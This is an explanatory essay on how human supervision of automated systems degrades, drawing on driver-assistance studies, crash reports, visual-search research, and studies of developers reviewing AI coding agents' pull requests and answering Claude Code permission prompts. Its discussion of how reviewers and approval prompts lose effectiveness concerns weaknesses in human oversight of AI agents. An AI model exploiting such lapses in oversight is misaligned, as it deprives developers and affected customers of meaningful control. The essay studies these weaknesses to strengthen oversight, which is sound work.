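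Stricter rules can make such glances less effective. To earn top ratings from Euro NCAP, which assesses the safety of new cars in Europe, a car must alert drivers after they look away for three seconds. It must also alert them when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within 30 seconds, and only a two-second look at the road resets the total. None of the San Antonio driver's last three glances at the road would have been long enough to reset it. The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026. The United States had no equivalent standard when the NTSB called for one in March 2026.

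The NTSB still considers a camera combined with a torque sensor better than a torque sensor alone. That seems right, because a driver has to look at the road to notice a stationary car but doesn't have to nudge the wheel. Even so, a driver can look at the road for two seconds and take nothing in, much as Bainbridge's operators could write down readings without registering them.

### Systems that let the driver steer

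Another way to keep drivers involved is to let them do some of the steering. A driver passing a wide lorry usually moves over a little within the lane. Some lane-centring systems stay on while the driver does this, and others switch off. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2024), in *Design intent gets lost in translation*, surveyed 1,260 owners who regularly used one type or the other. Ford's and Nissan's systems stayed on, while Tesla's and General Motors' switched off.

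The owners watched three videos filmed from a car like their own with the automation on. In the first, the road was clear. In the second, the car passed a pickup and trailer that were touching the lane line, and in the third, the pickup and trailer had been swerving in and out of their lane. In the second video, owners of systems that allow shared steering were 26% more likely than the other owners to say they would steer to one side, and 40% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel. In the third, they were 29% more likely and 48% less likely. On the clear road, the two groups hardly differed in what they said they would do with their hands.

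The percentages for hands look large partly because so few people in either group said they would drive hands-free. With the trailer swerving ahead, about 10% of Tesla and GM owners and 5% of Ford and Nissan owners said they would.

Alexandra Mueller, who led the research, suggests in IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) that if a system switches off whenever the driver steers, drivers may be reluctant to intervene because it is "a pain to reactivate the system again and again". This is plausible, but drivers who are tired of reactivating a system should know that it switches off. In the survey, most owners in all four groups thought their system stayed on when they steered, and few Tesla or GM owners said that theirs switched off completely. Mueller's answer is that the influence may be implicit.

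The survey can't establish that shared steering caused the difference, because the owners had chosen their cars. People who like to stay involved in driving may prefer a Ford or a Nissan, or people who want the car to do everything may prefer a Tesla. Mueller and colleagues allowed for how often owners drove hands-free in general and what they said they would do without the system, but these adjustments can't remove every difference between the groups. The survey also covered only four makes, so something else that Ford and Nissan have in common could be responsible. And the owners were watching a video at home and saying what they would do, not driving. A better test would be to lend people the same car, choose at random whether its lane centring stays on when they steer, and record what they do on the road.

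### What a click might come to measure

The Tesla trial suggests the hypothesis that a check that requires only a click will eventually show only that the user clicked. Like the attention reminder, a permission prompt interrupts someone who may be busy with something else. The same small action dismisses it every time, and usually nothing bad follows. A developer who sees forty of these prompts in an afternoon might learn the quickest response that lets the work continue, as the drivers seem to have done.

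Prompts might remain effective for longer than reminders. Approving a prompt is a decision about a specific action, which the prompt normally shows, whereas a nudge of the wheel carries no information about the road. The agent also waits for an answer, so the developer has time to read. However, a Tesla driver who ignores the reminders eventually loses Autopilot for the trip, while a developer who approves a command without reading it faces no immediate penalty and may never find out that it was a mistake.

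Designers could copy Euro NCAP's two-second rule by briefly disabling an agent's approve button, but users might learn to wait without reading. Letting users edit a proposed command without ending the run would be closer to shared steering, though even in cars, the evidence that shared steering keeps drivers engaged is weak.

If the hypothesis is right, experienced users should spend less time on each prompt than new users and approve a dangerous command almost as readily as a harmless one. A high approval rate alone would not confirm it, since the requests may deserve approval. Researchers could test it better by adding a few requests that users ought to refuse to the ordinary ones, then checking whether users catch fewer of them after three months than in their first week.

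## A crash after three years without one: judging rare failures

Raffi Krikorian once ran Uber's self-driving division, where his team trained drivers to step in when a test car made a mistake. He later used Full Self-Driving in his own Tesla for three years without trouble. Then, in autumn 2025, he hit a concrete wall on a drive with the system on and his children in the car. Krikorian described the crash in the April 2026 issue of *The Atlantic*.

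### What Krikorian knows and what he infers

He was taking his son to a Boy Scouts meeting through residential streets in the Bay Area, a drive the family had done hundreds of times, and his hands were on the wheel. During a turn, the wheel jerked one way and then the other, and the car slowed unexpectedly. He turned the wheel to take over, and at some point in those few seconds the car hit a wall. He had a concussion and a stiff neck, the children were unhurt, and the car was a write-off.

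He knows much less about the cause. His memory is hazy, and part of his account comes from one of his sons, who saw the crash from the back seat. He can't say what the system was doing, and he accepts that he doesn't know enough to blame Tesla's technology. The car may have steered badly, or he may have turned a recoverable wobble into a collision.

He also infers that three years of smooth driving had lulled him into monitoring instead of steering. That is plausible, but he gives no data on his attention in the first year or on the day of the crash. He writes that the car logs hand position and whether the driver is watching the road, but that drivers can struggle to get these records from Tesla. By his own account, he noticed that something was wrong and acted, so if his supervision failed, the problem may have been how he took over rather than inattention.

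Krikorian then compares his car with chatbots: "Cars train us mile by mile; AI trains us week by week." In the first week, he writes, people read a chatbot's output carefully, and by the third they copy and paste it unread, although the chatbot still makes mistakes. One large difference he sees is that he felt the car's failure at once, whereas people may notice a chatbot's error only after they have sent the email or shipped the code. His example is a New York lawyer whom a court sanctioned in 2023 for citing six cases that ChatGPT had invented.

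The three weeks are an illustration, and the lawyer's case shows that one person failed to check but doesn't show that he used to check more. Krikorian's crash still raises the question of why someone who knows that a system can fail is unready when it does, and driving research can help answer it.

### What a clean record can rule out

Three years without a crash feels like strong evidence that a system is safe. To measure how strong, we can assume the system has the same probability of failure, p, on every trial, where a trial might be a mile, a trip or a task. The chance of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%. At any higher rate, n trials in a row without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time.

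Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n, a result statisticians call the rule of three.

A driver who covers 10,000 miles a year has 30,000 crash-free miles after three years, so the upper bound on the crash rate is 3/30,000, or one crash per 10,000 miles. A car that crashed that often would crash nearly a hundred times as often as Teslas driven without Autopilot, which crash about once every 963,000 miles, according to Tesla figures reported by Fortune (2026). Tesla says that rate is better than the US average, so the gap with ordinary drivers is somewhat smaller, but still very wide.

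The bound is a worst case, and the true rate is probably far lower. But safe and unsafe cars give their drivers similar records. If a model of car crashed ten times as often as Tesla reports for driving without Autopilot, about 73% of its owners would still have no crash in 30,000 miles. To bring the upper bound down to Tesla's figure of one crash per 963,000 miles, a driver would need about 2.9 million miles without a crash, which would take 290 years at the same annual mileage.

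The same arithmetic applies to agents. After 300 tasks without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3/300, or 1%. A developer who gives an agent ten tasks a day would reach 300 in six working weeks and might well feel that he knew the agent thoroughly by then. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a thousand would take 3,000 tasks without a failure, which at that pace is well over a year of work.

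Even these bounds depend on some generous assumptions:

- **Independent trials.** If the 300 tasks were really 30 groups of ten near-identical ones, and the agent gets either all of a group right or all of it wrong, they amount to about 30 trials. The upper bound is then nearly 10%.
- **Similar conditions.** Krikorian at first used Full Self-Driving by default only on highways. One day he tried it on a local road, it worked well, and it became a habit. His highway miles were weak evidence about residential turns.
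- **An unchanged system.** After a software update, the old record describes a system that the supervisor may no longer be using.
- **Failures that someone notices.** If the developer's checks catch only half of the agent's failures, 300 apparently clean tasks give an upper bound of 2%, not 1%.

Supervisors can learn more from their experience by counting the failures they correct as well as the disasters. A driver who has never crashed but has had to correct the steering twelve times has seen twelve failures, and can learn where they tend to happen. A developer can learn the same way by noting every mistake he fixes before merging.

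Drivers can also draw on other people's experience. Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles with Autopilot on, based on far more driving than any one person could do. But drivers choose where to use Autopilot, which distorts comparisons with manual driving, as in Utah. The figure also comes from supervised cars, so it can't show how often they would crash if drivers stopped watching. A driver who relaxes because of the figure removes some of the supervision that helped produce it.

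### Rare things are easier to miss

A supervisor with a perfect estimate of the failure rate might still overlook a failure when it came. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search for targets in images somewhat like those that airport baggage screeners see. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues attributed it to people giving up each search sooner when they keep answering "nothing there" and being right.

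Some of these misses are mistaken keypresses. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff had 20 young adults look for tools among pictures of toys, fruit, clothes and birds. Half of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. Those without the key missed 10% of the tools when half the displays contained one and 31% when only 2% did. For those with the key, the miss rates were 4% and 10%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Many people had evidently seen the tool but pressed "absent" out of habit. An undo button could help a developer in the same way if he notices the mistake before the command does its damage.

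Fleck and Mitroff doubted that haste of this kind explained errors in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image. They cited an earlier study that had found no significant prevalence effect among radiologists. A later experiment, reported by WBUR (2011), did find one. Researchers mixed 100 test cases, half of them with cancer, into radiologists' normal work, where cancer is rare, and the radiologists missed 30% of the cancers. When they read the same cases in one sitting, they missed 12%. The two settings differed in more than prevalence, since in the second the radiologists knew that every case was a test. Still, the result suggests that spending half a minute on each image doesn't eliminate the effect.

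Boredom may be a large part of why people miss targets more often when they are rare. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 60 people searched for a letter T among Ls and were asked, after a quarter of the trials, whether they had been thinking about the task. Targets appeared on 10% of trials for one group and 50% for the other. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of this prevalence effect, which would make the effect similar to the vigilance decrement. But mind wandering can't be the whole explanation, because it made people slower to say that there was no target, while low prevalence made them quicker.

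How well people spot a type of target also depends on how often that particular type appears. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes a baggage-screening game in which players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. If code review works similarly, a developer who finds small bugs in an agent's work every day could still be badly prepared to catch the one change that exposes customer data.

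Telling people to try harder seems to do little. *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, a Scientific American article by one of the prevalence researchers, argues that searchers have surprisingly little voluntary control over the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes experiments in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies, including slowing people down and having them work in pairs. Detection improved only when they inserted bursts of trials with frequent targets and told people how they had done, but this also led to more false alarms. Planting a dangerous command among permission prompts would apply the same idea.

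All these people were searching still images for something they could have described beforehand. Code review also involves long runs of harmless material, but the reviewer often doesn't know what the error will look like, which probably makes the task harder. Driving differs more, because the driver moves with the car when it drifts out of its lane and may feel the failure before she sees it.

### Seeing the obstacle and waiting for the car

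Some drivers see the danger and do nothing. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018) studied 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving, on a test track in Sweden. Each supervised a car that steered itself and kept its distance from the car in front, at up to 70 km/h (43 mph). It did this almost faultlessly for half an hour. Then the car in front swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag about three seconds ahead. Drivers could also have glimpsed the obstacle from a crest more than ten seconds before they reached it.

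In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only brief instructions to supervise the car and no attention reminders. The test car braked by itself. One driver was asleep, and six steered away, only one of whom started before the brakes came on.

The other 76 had attention reminders and were told about the system's limits. This time the car did not brake. Sixteen read a short manual. The other 60 had half an hour of training, which explained that the car would not detect objects in the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer. Half of the trained group also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

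| Preparation | Hands on wheel required | Obstacle | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | No | Bag | 16 | 5 |
| Training | No | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | No | Car | 15 | 3 |
| Training | Yes | Bag | 15 | 4 |
| Training | Yes | Car | 15 | 5 |

Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the obstacle. The groups are too small to rank the conditions, but neither the training nor the hands-on rule came close to preventing crashes. Reminders did keep drivers' eyes on the road. In *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reviewed video of the same 76 drivers and found that all but one were looking ahead throughout the last two seconds. About half of those who crashed never began to steer.

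Victor and colleagues concluded that these drivers expected the car to deal with the obstacle. One recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". Of the 46 drivers who reported high trust in the car to handle the situation, 21 crashed, while none of the other 30 did. The typical high-trust driver began steering 1.1 seconds before reaching the obstacle, compared with 1.9 seconds for the typical low-trust driver. However, the researchers asked about trust only afterwards, and drivers who had just hit the balloon obstacle may have explained the crash to themselves by saying that they had trusted the car.

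Pipkorn and colleagues noted that most of the drivers who crashed had also paid little visual attention to the road ahead during the half-hour before the obstacle appeared. So inattention and wrong expectations may have combined to cause the crashes, with the earlier inattention making drivers slower to understand what they were looking at.

Drivers on the test track also had reasons to wait for the car to act. A safety driver sat in the back seat, there was no other traffic, and the obstacles were soft. Some of the drivers who hit the bag said the crash probably wouldn't have been dangerous. The 28% is therefore a poor guide to how often drivers would crash on a motorway. It is better evidence that a person can watch the road, know the rule and still wait for the car to act.

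*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, gives this some support. It found that drivers responded to hazards later and closer to a collision under partial automation than in manual driving. But the one significant difference in how soon they first looked at a hazard may have been due to chance.

Half an hour of good driving by the car was enough to produce this expectation, even in people who had heard that it would not stop for objects. Similarly, a developer who has had months of good results from an agent might see that a change removes a check on discount codes and assume the agent has moved the check elsewhere, instead of asking why it is gone. Requiring him to open every file would not prevent this, just as having hands on the wheel did not prevent the crashes.

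### One second in Tempe

Anyone who waits for the automation to act, or who isn't looking at all, uses up the time left to intervene. A fatal crash involving a test vehicle from Uber's self-driving division in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows how little time there can be. Krikorian, who ran the division for two years, writes that nobody was injured in its early pilot programmes during that time. The system was experimental, not a Level 2 product, but the operator had much the same job as a Level 2 driver.

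The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a collision with a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road at night, away from any crossing. The car was travelling at 45 mph when the sequence of events began.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detect the pedestrian, but the software never identifies her as one |
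| 3.9 | The car leaves a curve, and an attentive driver would have the pedestrian in view |
| About 2 | Last chance to stop short of her with full braking |
| 1.2 | The software judges a collision imminent, but holds back braking for a second |
| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer |

The operator began steering about a second after she looked up, which is not unusually slow. But she looked up about a second too late for braking to stop the car before it hit the pedestrian, who died. At 45 mph, a car travels about 20 metres in a second.

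The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause. Records showed that a television programme was streaming to her phone for the whole trip, and that she spent nearly a third of it looking down. The NTSB called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, and also blamed Uber for failing to guard against it. This explanation is reasonable, although the report has no record of how closely she watched the road on her earliest drives to compare with this one.

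She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. Even if every run had gone perfectly, the rule of three would allow a failure rate of up to about 4% per run. She could learn even less from those runs about the danger she met, because Uber's software had no provision for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and a run tested this weakness only when somebody crossed that way. Likewise, a developer's 300 failure-free tasks could include hardly any that test the agent's worst weakness.

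### When it pays to check less

Supervisors can't check everything, and a developer who checks less after 300 tasks without a failure may be making a sensible choice. A check takes time whether or not it finds anything. It is worth making if p × d × L is greater than c, where p is the probability of failure, d is the share of failures the check catches, L is the loss from an uncaught failure and c is the value of the time the check takes.

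Suppose that checking one task takes the developer ten minutes and catches 80% of failures. Using invented costs for failures at his online shop, the table shows the failure rate at which checking breaks even, and how many tasks without a failure he would need to be 95% confident that the true rate is lower.

| Failure | Cost if uncaught | Break-even failure rate | Clean tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|
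| Clumsy wording on a help page | 30 minutes | About 2 in 5 | 6 |
| Discount bug that overcharges customers | 100 hours | 1 in 480 | About 1,440 |
| Loss of the order database | 5,000 hours | 1 in 24,000 | About 72,000 |

For help pages, the developer has more than enough evidence to stop checking. (With so few tasks, 3/n is too rough, so the 6 comes from the full formula.) For any task that could delete the database, 300 clean results are almost irrelevant, and he should keep checking unless he has another reason to think a deletion is practically impossible, such as the agent lacking permission to delete anything.

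The discount bug is harder to judge. Each check takes ten minutes. If the agent makes this mistake once in 1,000 tasks, a check saves an average of 4.8 minutes, for a net loss of about five. If it makes the mistake once in 100 tasks, a check saves an average of 48 minutes, for a net gain of 38. The developer's record is consistent with both rates. He would lose much more time by wrongly skipping the check than by wrongly making it, so he should probably keep checking until he has better evidence. Waiting for 1,440 clean tasks may be too strict, though, especially if other developers have published results for the same agent on similar work.

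This reply defends people who check less where failures do little harm. It gives less support to a general decline in checking, because people don't match their attention closely enough to the harm a failure would do. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people detected rare targets better when the rewards for finding different targets were unequal, so stakes make some difference. But when reward and prevalence favored different targets, prevalence had the stronger effect. A developer with the same tendency would stay alert for the clumsy wording he sees every week and miss the overcharging bug he has never seen.

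Skipping a check is also different from doing it badly. Someone who decides not to read help pages saves ten minutes on each, but skimming the payment code while distracted may take the same ten minutes as a careful check and catch 20% of failures instead of 80%. At one failure in 100 tasks, that cuts the average saving on the discount bug from 48 minutes to 12. At one in 300, the skimmed check saves an average of 4 minutes, less than the ten it takes, while a careful one still saves 16.

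Whether the check is worth doing also depends on whose losses the developer counts. The shop's customers have no say in how he reviews his code, just as the pedestrian in Tempe had no say in how closely the operator watched. If he counts only his own time, the overcharging bug might mean an afternoon of apologies, and skipping the check will seem sensible long before the risk to customers is low enough to justify it.

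## Seven months of reviewing code written by agents

Before judging whether developers are sensible or careless to check less after a run of good results, we need to know whether they do check less. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who reviewed agents' pull requests over seven months, mostly in 2025. It used records from GitHub, the site where many open-source projects keep their code, which show who reviewed each pull request, when, what they wrote and whether they approved it. With experience, these reviewers approved more and commented less, much as drivers in the Volvo trials did more things besides driving as the weeks passed.

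### The same reviewers, early and late

The pull requests went to projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks) and came mainly from the agents Copilot, Devin, Codex and Cursor. The researchers selected everyone who had reviewed ten or more of them, which gave 11,429 reviews. They put each person's reviews in date order, split them at the midpoint and compared the two halves. This compares each reviewer with their own earlier reviews, so differences between strict and lenient people can't explain the result.

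For other measures, they pooled everyone's reviews, sorted them from the reviewers' first to their latest, and divided them into tenths.

| Measure | Early | Late | Groups compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews that approve | 30.1% | 36.8% | Halves |
| Reviews that approve | 27.9% | 42.4% | First and last tenth |
| Reviews that request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% | First and last tenth |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 | First and last tenth |
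| Median delay before a review | 3.9 hours | 13.5 hours | Halves |

Yu and colleagues describe the fall in change requests as a difference between the first and second halves, but the two figures they give also appear in their breakdown by tenths. Averaging the tenths gives about 8.9% for the first half and 6.7% for the second, a smaller fall.

In more than half of the reviews, the reviewer only commented, so an approval rate of 30% doesn't mean that the other 70% were rejections. The researchers also counted reviews, not pull requests, and one pull request can go through several. If a reviewer comments twice on a change and then approves it, one review in three is an approval. If the next change needs only one round of comments before approval, the figure is one in two. Some of the rise could therefore come from agents needing fewer corrections. The longer delays count against this explanation,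 because with fewer rounds the typical review should come sooner after the pull request opened.

Of the 400 reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less approving and 20% did not change.

Few of the 400 reviewers had seven months of recorded experience, and half had written 17 reviews or fewer. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (Pinna, Gong and colleagues, 2026) analysed part of the same dataset, in which the records for Copilot, Codex and Cursor begin in May 2025 and end in July. Of the 400 reviewers, 241 had reviewed Copilot's work at least five times. For many people, the study therefore covers about ten weeks with an agent, not much longer than the Utah drivers had their cars.

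### Who contributes the last tenth

The rise of 14.5 percentage points between the first and last tenths is more than twice the rise between halves. The researchers don't make clear how they formed the tenths, so part of the 14.5-point rise could reflect a change in who was reviewing.

If the reviews were sorted by review number, the first tenth would contain roughly the first three reviews by each of the 400 people. The last tenth would come from the few who wrote the most, since only 52 people wrote 50 or more. If those 52 approved 42% of the time from their first day and everyone else approved 28%, the approval rate would rise across the tenths even if no one became more likely to approve. The Volvo trial had a similar problem, because cautious drivers may have stopped using the automation.

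If the researchers instead divided each person's own reviews into tenths, everyone would contribute to every group and this problem would largely disappear. The larger gap would then be mostly due to comparing groups that are further apart. The midpoints of the two halves are half a reviewer's history apart, while those of the first and last tenths are nine-tenths of it apart. A steady rise that produces a gap of 6.7 points between the halves would therefore produce one of about 12 between the first and last tenths. The remaining 2.5 points could easily be due to chance, since each tenth holds only about 1,140 reviews.

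The comparison of halves is safer to rely on. Giving every reviewer equal weight, however many reviews they wrote, changes the result only slightly, to a rise of 6.1 points.

### Human-written code in the same projects

To test whether reviewers had become more lenient with everyone, Yu and colleagues collected reviews of 6,618 pull requests labelled as human-written from the same projects. In January 2025, reviewers approved human-written work 37.8% of the time and agents' work 30.7% of the time. By June, the rate for human-written work had fallen to 29.1%, and the rate for agents' work was about 10 points higher. The rate for human-written work fell further in July, to 22.2%, but that figure is based on only 207 reviews.

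General leniency can't easily explain why one line rises while the other falls. But the comparison is by month and doesn't follow individual reviewers, because only 26 had enough agent reviews in both periods. The agents also changed, from mostly Devin in January to a mix of several in July.

Some of the "human" code probably came from agents too. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) checked the human-written sample in the same dataset and removed 1,044 pull requests that agents had created, leaving 5,574. These add up to exactly 6,618, so Yu and colleagues seem to have used the uncleaned sample. About one in six of their human pull requests would then be mislabelled. This would tend to make the two trends look more alike, so the true gap may be wider than they found.

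Duma and colleagues also show how much supervision such a study misses. Of 33,596 agent pull requests, 61% had no recorded review, and people took part in reviewing only 16%. A maintainer who started merging an agent's work without reviewing it would drop out of Yu and colleagues' figures, even though that would be the clearest case of checking less.

### Justified trust, workload or habituation

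Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned that the agents' code deserves approval, they may have had too much to review, or they may have become habituated, approving by reflex after many uneventful reviews. The researchers favour habituation under a growing workload, but their evidence doesn't distinguish between the three as well as they suggest.

The trust could be justified in two ways. The first is that the agents improved, which is plausible because all four received updates during 2025. The study didn't measure code quality, so it can't rule this out. Pull requests stayed about the same size, but size doesn't show whether the code is good. Merge rates give some indication of quality. Pinna and colleagues found a consistent rise only for Devin, from around 60% to 80% over 32 weeks, while Copilot's rate stayed level. Yet approvals rose by 9.1 points among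 Copilot's reviewers and by only 3.8 among Devin's, the opposite of what we would expect if better code were the main cause. This evidence is weak because merge rates depend on the reviewers' own standards, and because Copilot took on more new features over the period, which projects accept less often than documentation.

In the other version, the code was no better in July than in May, but reviewers had learned how good it was and dropped some needless caution. A steady merge rate is consistent with this, but most reviewers had seen too few pull requests to learn much from their own reviews. By the exact formula behind the rule of three, even 17 faultless pull requests in a row would rule out only failure rates above about 16%. Reviewers could also draw on colleagues' experience and judge the code in front of them, so their trust may have had better grounds than their own tally.

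Yu and colleagues argue against justified trust as the explanation mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate barely moved wrote about as many as before. The researchers reason that people who had only updated their trust would have kept inspecting just as closely. But reviewers usually comment when they have found something to say, and someone who reads every line of a sound change may approve it without commenting, so better code would produce the same pattern. Duma and colleagues classed 28% of human comments on agents' pull requests as instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix a failing check. A reviewer who gives better instructions at the outset will write fewer of these later without reading any less.

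Workload could explain the longer delays, since a pull request that waits 13 hours has probably spent most of that time in a queue. It explains the results for human-written code less well, because an overloaded reviewer should approve everyone's work more readily, unless she saves her limited time for her colleagues' code. Longer delays were also not significantly associated with more approvals.

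The best evidence for habituation is that approval seemed to follow experience rather than the date. The researchers fitted a separate model for each of 343 reviewers, predicting approval from the number of reviews the person had written and the date. Approval rose with experience for 65% of them and with the date for 46%. But a person's review count and the date increase together, so their effects are very hard to separate with 17 reviews. Justified trust also requires experience, so a reviewer who has learned something from 40 pull requests would produce the same coefficient as one who has stopped reading after 40.

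Habituation remains a reasonable guess, and perhaps a stronger one for approvals of individual actions, which people can give with a click, without reading any code. Researchers could test for it by planting known defects in agents' pull requests, or bad requests among permission prompts. If reviewers' trust is justified, the experienced ones should approve more of the sound changes and still catch the defects.

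### A company that doubled its output

Workload is easier to study inside one company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of a business software firm whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that AI should double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-written.

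Output per active developer rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. Because more people were also contributing, the company's total output roughly tripled. The number of reviewers grew by only half, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
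| Human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An automated review | About 19% | About 84% |

These percentages seem to reflect a fixed amount of time for careful reading and a growing amount of work, rather than people putting less into reviewing. For every 100 pull requests in early 2025, there were 310 by April 2026. Based on the shares in the table, the number with written human comments rose from 39 to about 65, while the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved twice as many without comment as before.

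The company also treated AI-written code no more leniently than other code. He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, allowing for size, and found that the AI-written ones were just as likely to get a human review and drew about 9% more comments after the target. If reviewers had come to trust AI in particular, or had grown used to it, they should have reviewed the AI-written code less closely. Part of the decline also came from company policy rather than complacency, because the firm began sending some pull requests through automated review and approval, so they never reached a human reviewer.

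*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports a similar trend in open-source AI projects. By June 2026, human review comments per 1,000 lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate on AI-written pull requests and to 46% on the others. Because most of the decline affected both kinds of code, it can be explained by the volume of code rather than by trust in agents. Trust or habit could have contributed to the extra decline on AI-written code.

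Because comments measure reading only indirectly, Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding. Independent auditors would pick a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI's help. Their explanations could show whether a developer who merged a change without comment had understood it.

### What a revert can show

Reverts, which are pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly as a share of all pull requests. If reviewers at the company were missing more faults, one might expect that share to rise. The fall is the best evidence here that less human review did no harm, and it suggests there was no sudden wave of obviously broken code.

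The revert rate is a weaker measure of quality than it seems. A change is reverted only if someone notices a fault, traces it to that change and decides that undoing the whole change is the best remedy. Suppose an agent's change to the discount code overcharges one customer in fifty. If it also crashes the checkout page, the developer will probably revert it within the hour. If the page works and the overcharging is discovered six weeks later, other code may depend on the change by then, so he would write a fix instead, which the company's records would show as an ordinary pull request.

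Bug fixes at the company grew faster than output. He and colleagues estimate that AI use raised each developer's pull requests 1.8-fold and bug fixes 2.6-fold, but reverts only 1.4-fold. They can't tell whether the extra fixes repaired new faults or cleared a backlog of old ones. They found that developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature, but they checked only for follow-ups by the same developer, in the same repository, within two weeks.

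The number of bad changes can also grow while their share stays the same. If 2% of changes are bad and output doubles, customers encounter twice as many bad changes. Low revert rates could also have several explanations. The agents may have written good code, the automated reviewers may have caught what people no longer looked for, or human comments may never have prevented many reverts. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture defects, incidents or code that is hard to maintain.

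### What reviewers say about trust

By their own accounts, reviewers don't seem to approve AI-written code by reflex. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries and asked each the same questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Before inspecting the code, 64.9% would trust an AI-written change less, and 61.1% said they required more evidence to approve one. If they could not verify part of a change in time, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

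Experience seems to make little difference to this caution. Almost half of the respondents had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests, but the gap in trust was only slightly smaller among people who had reviewed more (a correlation of −0.13).

These answers seem to conflict with the GitHub records, in which reviewers approved agents' work more readily than people's by June 2025. The survey came later and covered a different group, although the researchers recruited some respondents from projects in the dataset that Yu and colleagues used. The researchers also asked about trust before reading the code, whereas reviewers decide on approval after reading it and judge the specific change, so a reviewer who distrusts agents in general could still approve a two-line correction to a help page.

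The gap may also be between trust and reliance, since it's easy to say in a questionnaire that you would block a doubtful change, but doing so in a real review takes time and perhaps an argument. The survey therefore can't rule out habituation.

Studies that survey the same people twice find that trust rises for some and falls for others. Shah, Porter and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants*, followed 71 students as they learned to use Copilot. After one class, 49% said their trust had risen and 17% said it had fallen. After a ten-day project on a large existing codebase, 39% reported a further rise and 37% a fall. Many of those whose trust fell cited mistakes in Copilot's code, which they saw more of because the work was harder.

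Vella and Blincoe (2026), in *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering*, surveyed 95 professional engineers in October 2024 and again six months later. They did not measure trust directly, but asked whether AI led people to spend more or less time on various tasks. Of those who answered both times, 40% moved towards more time reviewing code and 23% towards less, but this shift was not statistically significant. With reviewing, testing and debugging combined, there was a statistically significant shift from creating code towards checking it. The share who named maintainability as their main concern about AI rose from 3% to 19%.

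Most of these engineers were using assistants that suggest code as they type or chat, not agents that open pull requests, and 82% changed their combination of tools between the surveys. More time spent checking may also just mean there was more to check. One engineer recalled using the tools "a lot more cautiously with a lot more fact checking" six months earlier. Another was spending more time asking whether the code was correct, secure and maintainable, so an average across the two would show no change.

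## Permission prompts in Claude Code

A permission prompt appears while an agent is still working, whereas code review happens after it has finished. The prompt may be the last chance to stop an action such as deleting a database, which can do damage without leaving any trace in the code. Most of the evidence on how people answer these prompts concerns one coding agent, Claude Code, and much of it comes from its developer, Anthropic.

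### What the user sees

Suppose the developer at the online shop gives Claude Code his discount bug. In Manual mode, the standard setting until August 2026, the agent can read his project freely. According to Anthropic's documentation, the agent stops for approval before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (typed instructions to the computer) or reach the network. The developer can approve or refuse the action. Anthropic's *Configure permissions* also describes another answer, "Yes, and don't ask again", which he can pick to avoid later prompts of the same kind.

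He can also ask for a plan first. The agent then studies the code and proposes changes without editing anything. He can approve the plan and let the agent carry it out, approve it but check each edit, or send it back with comments.

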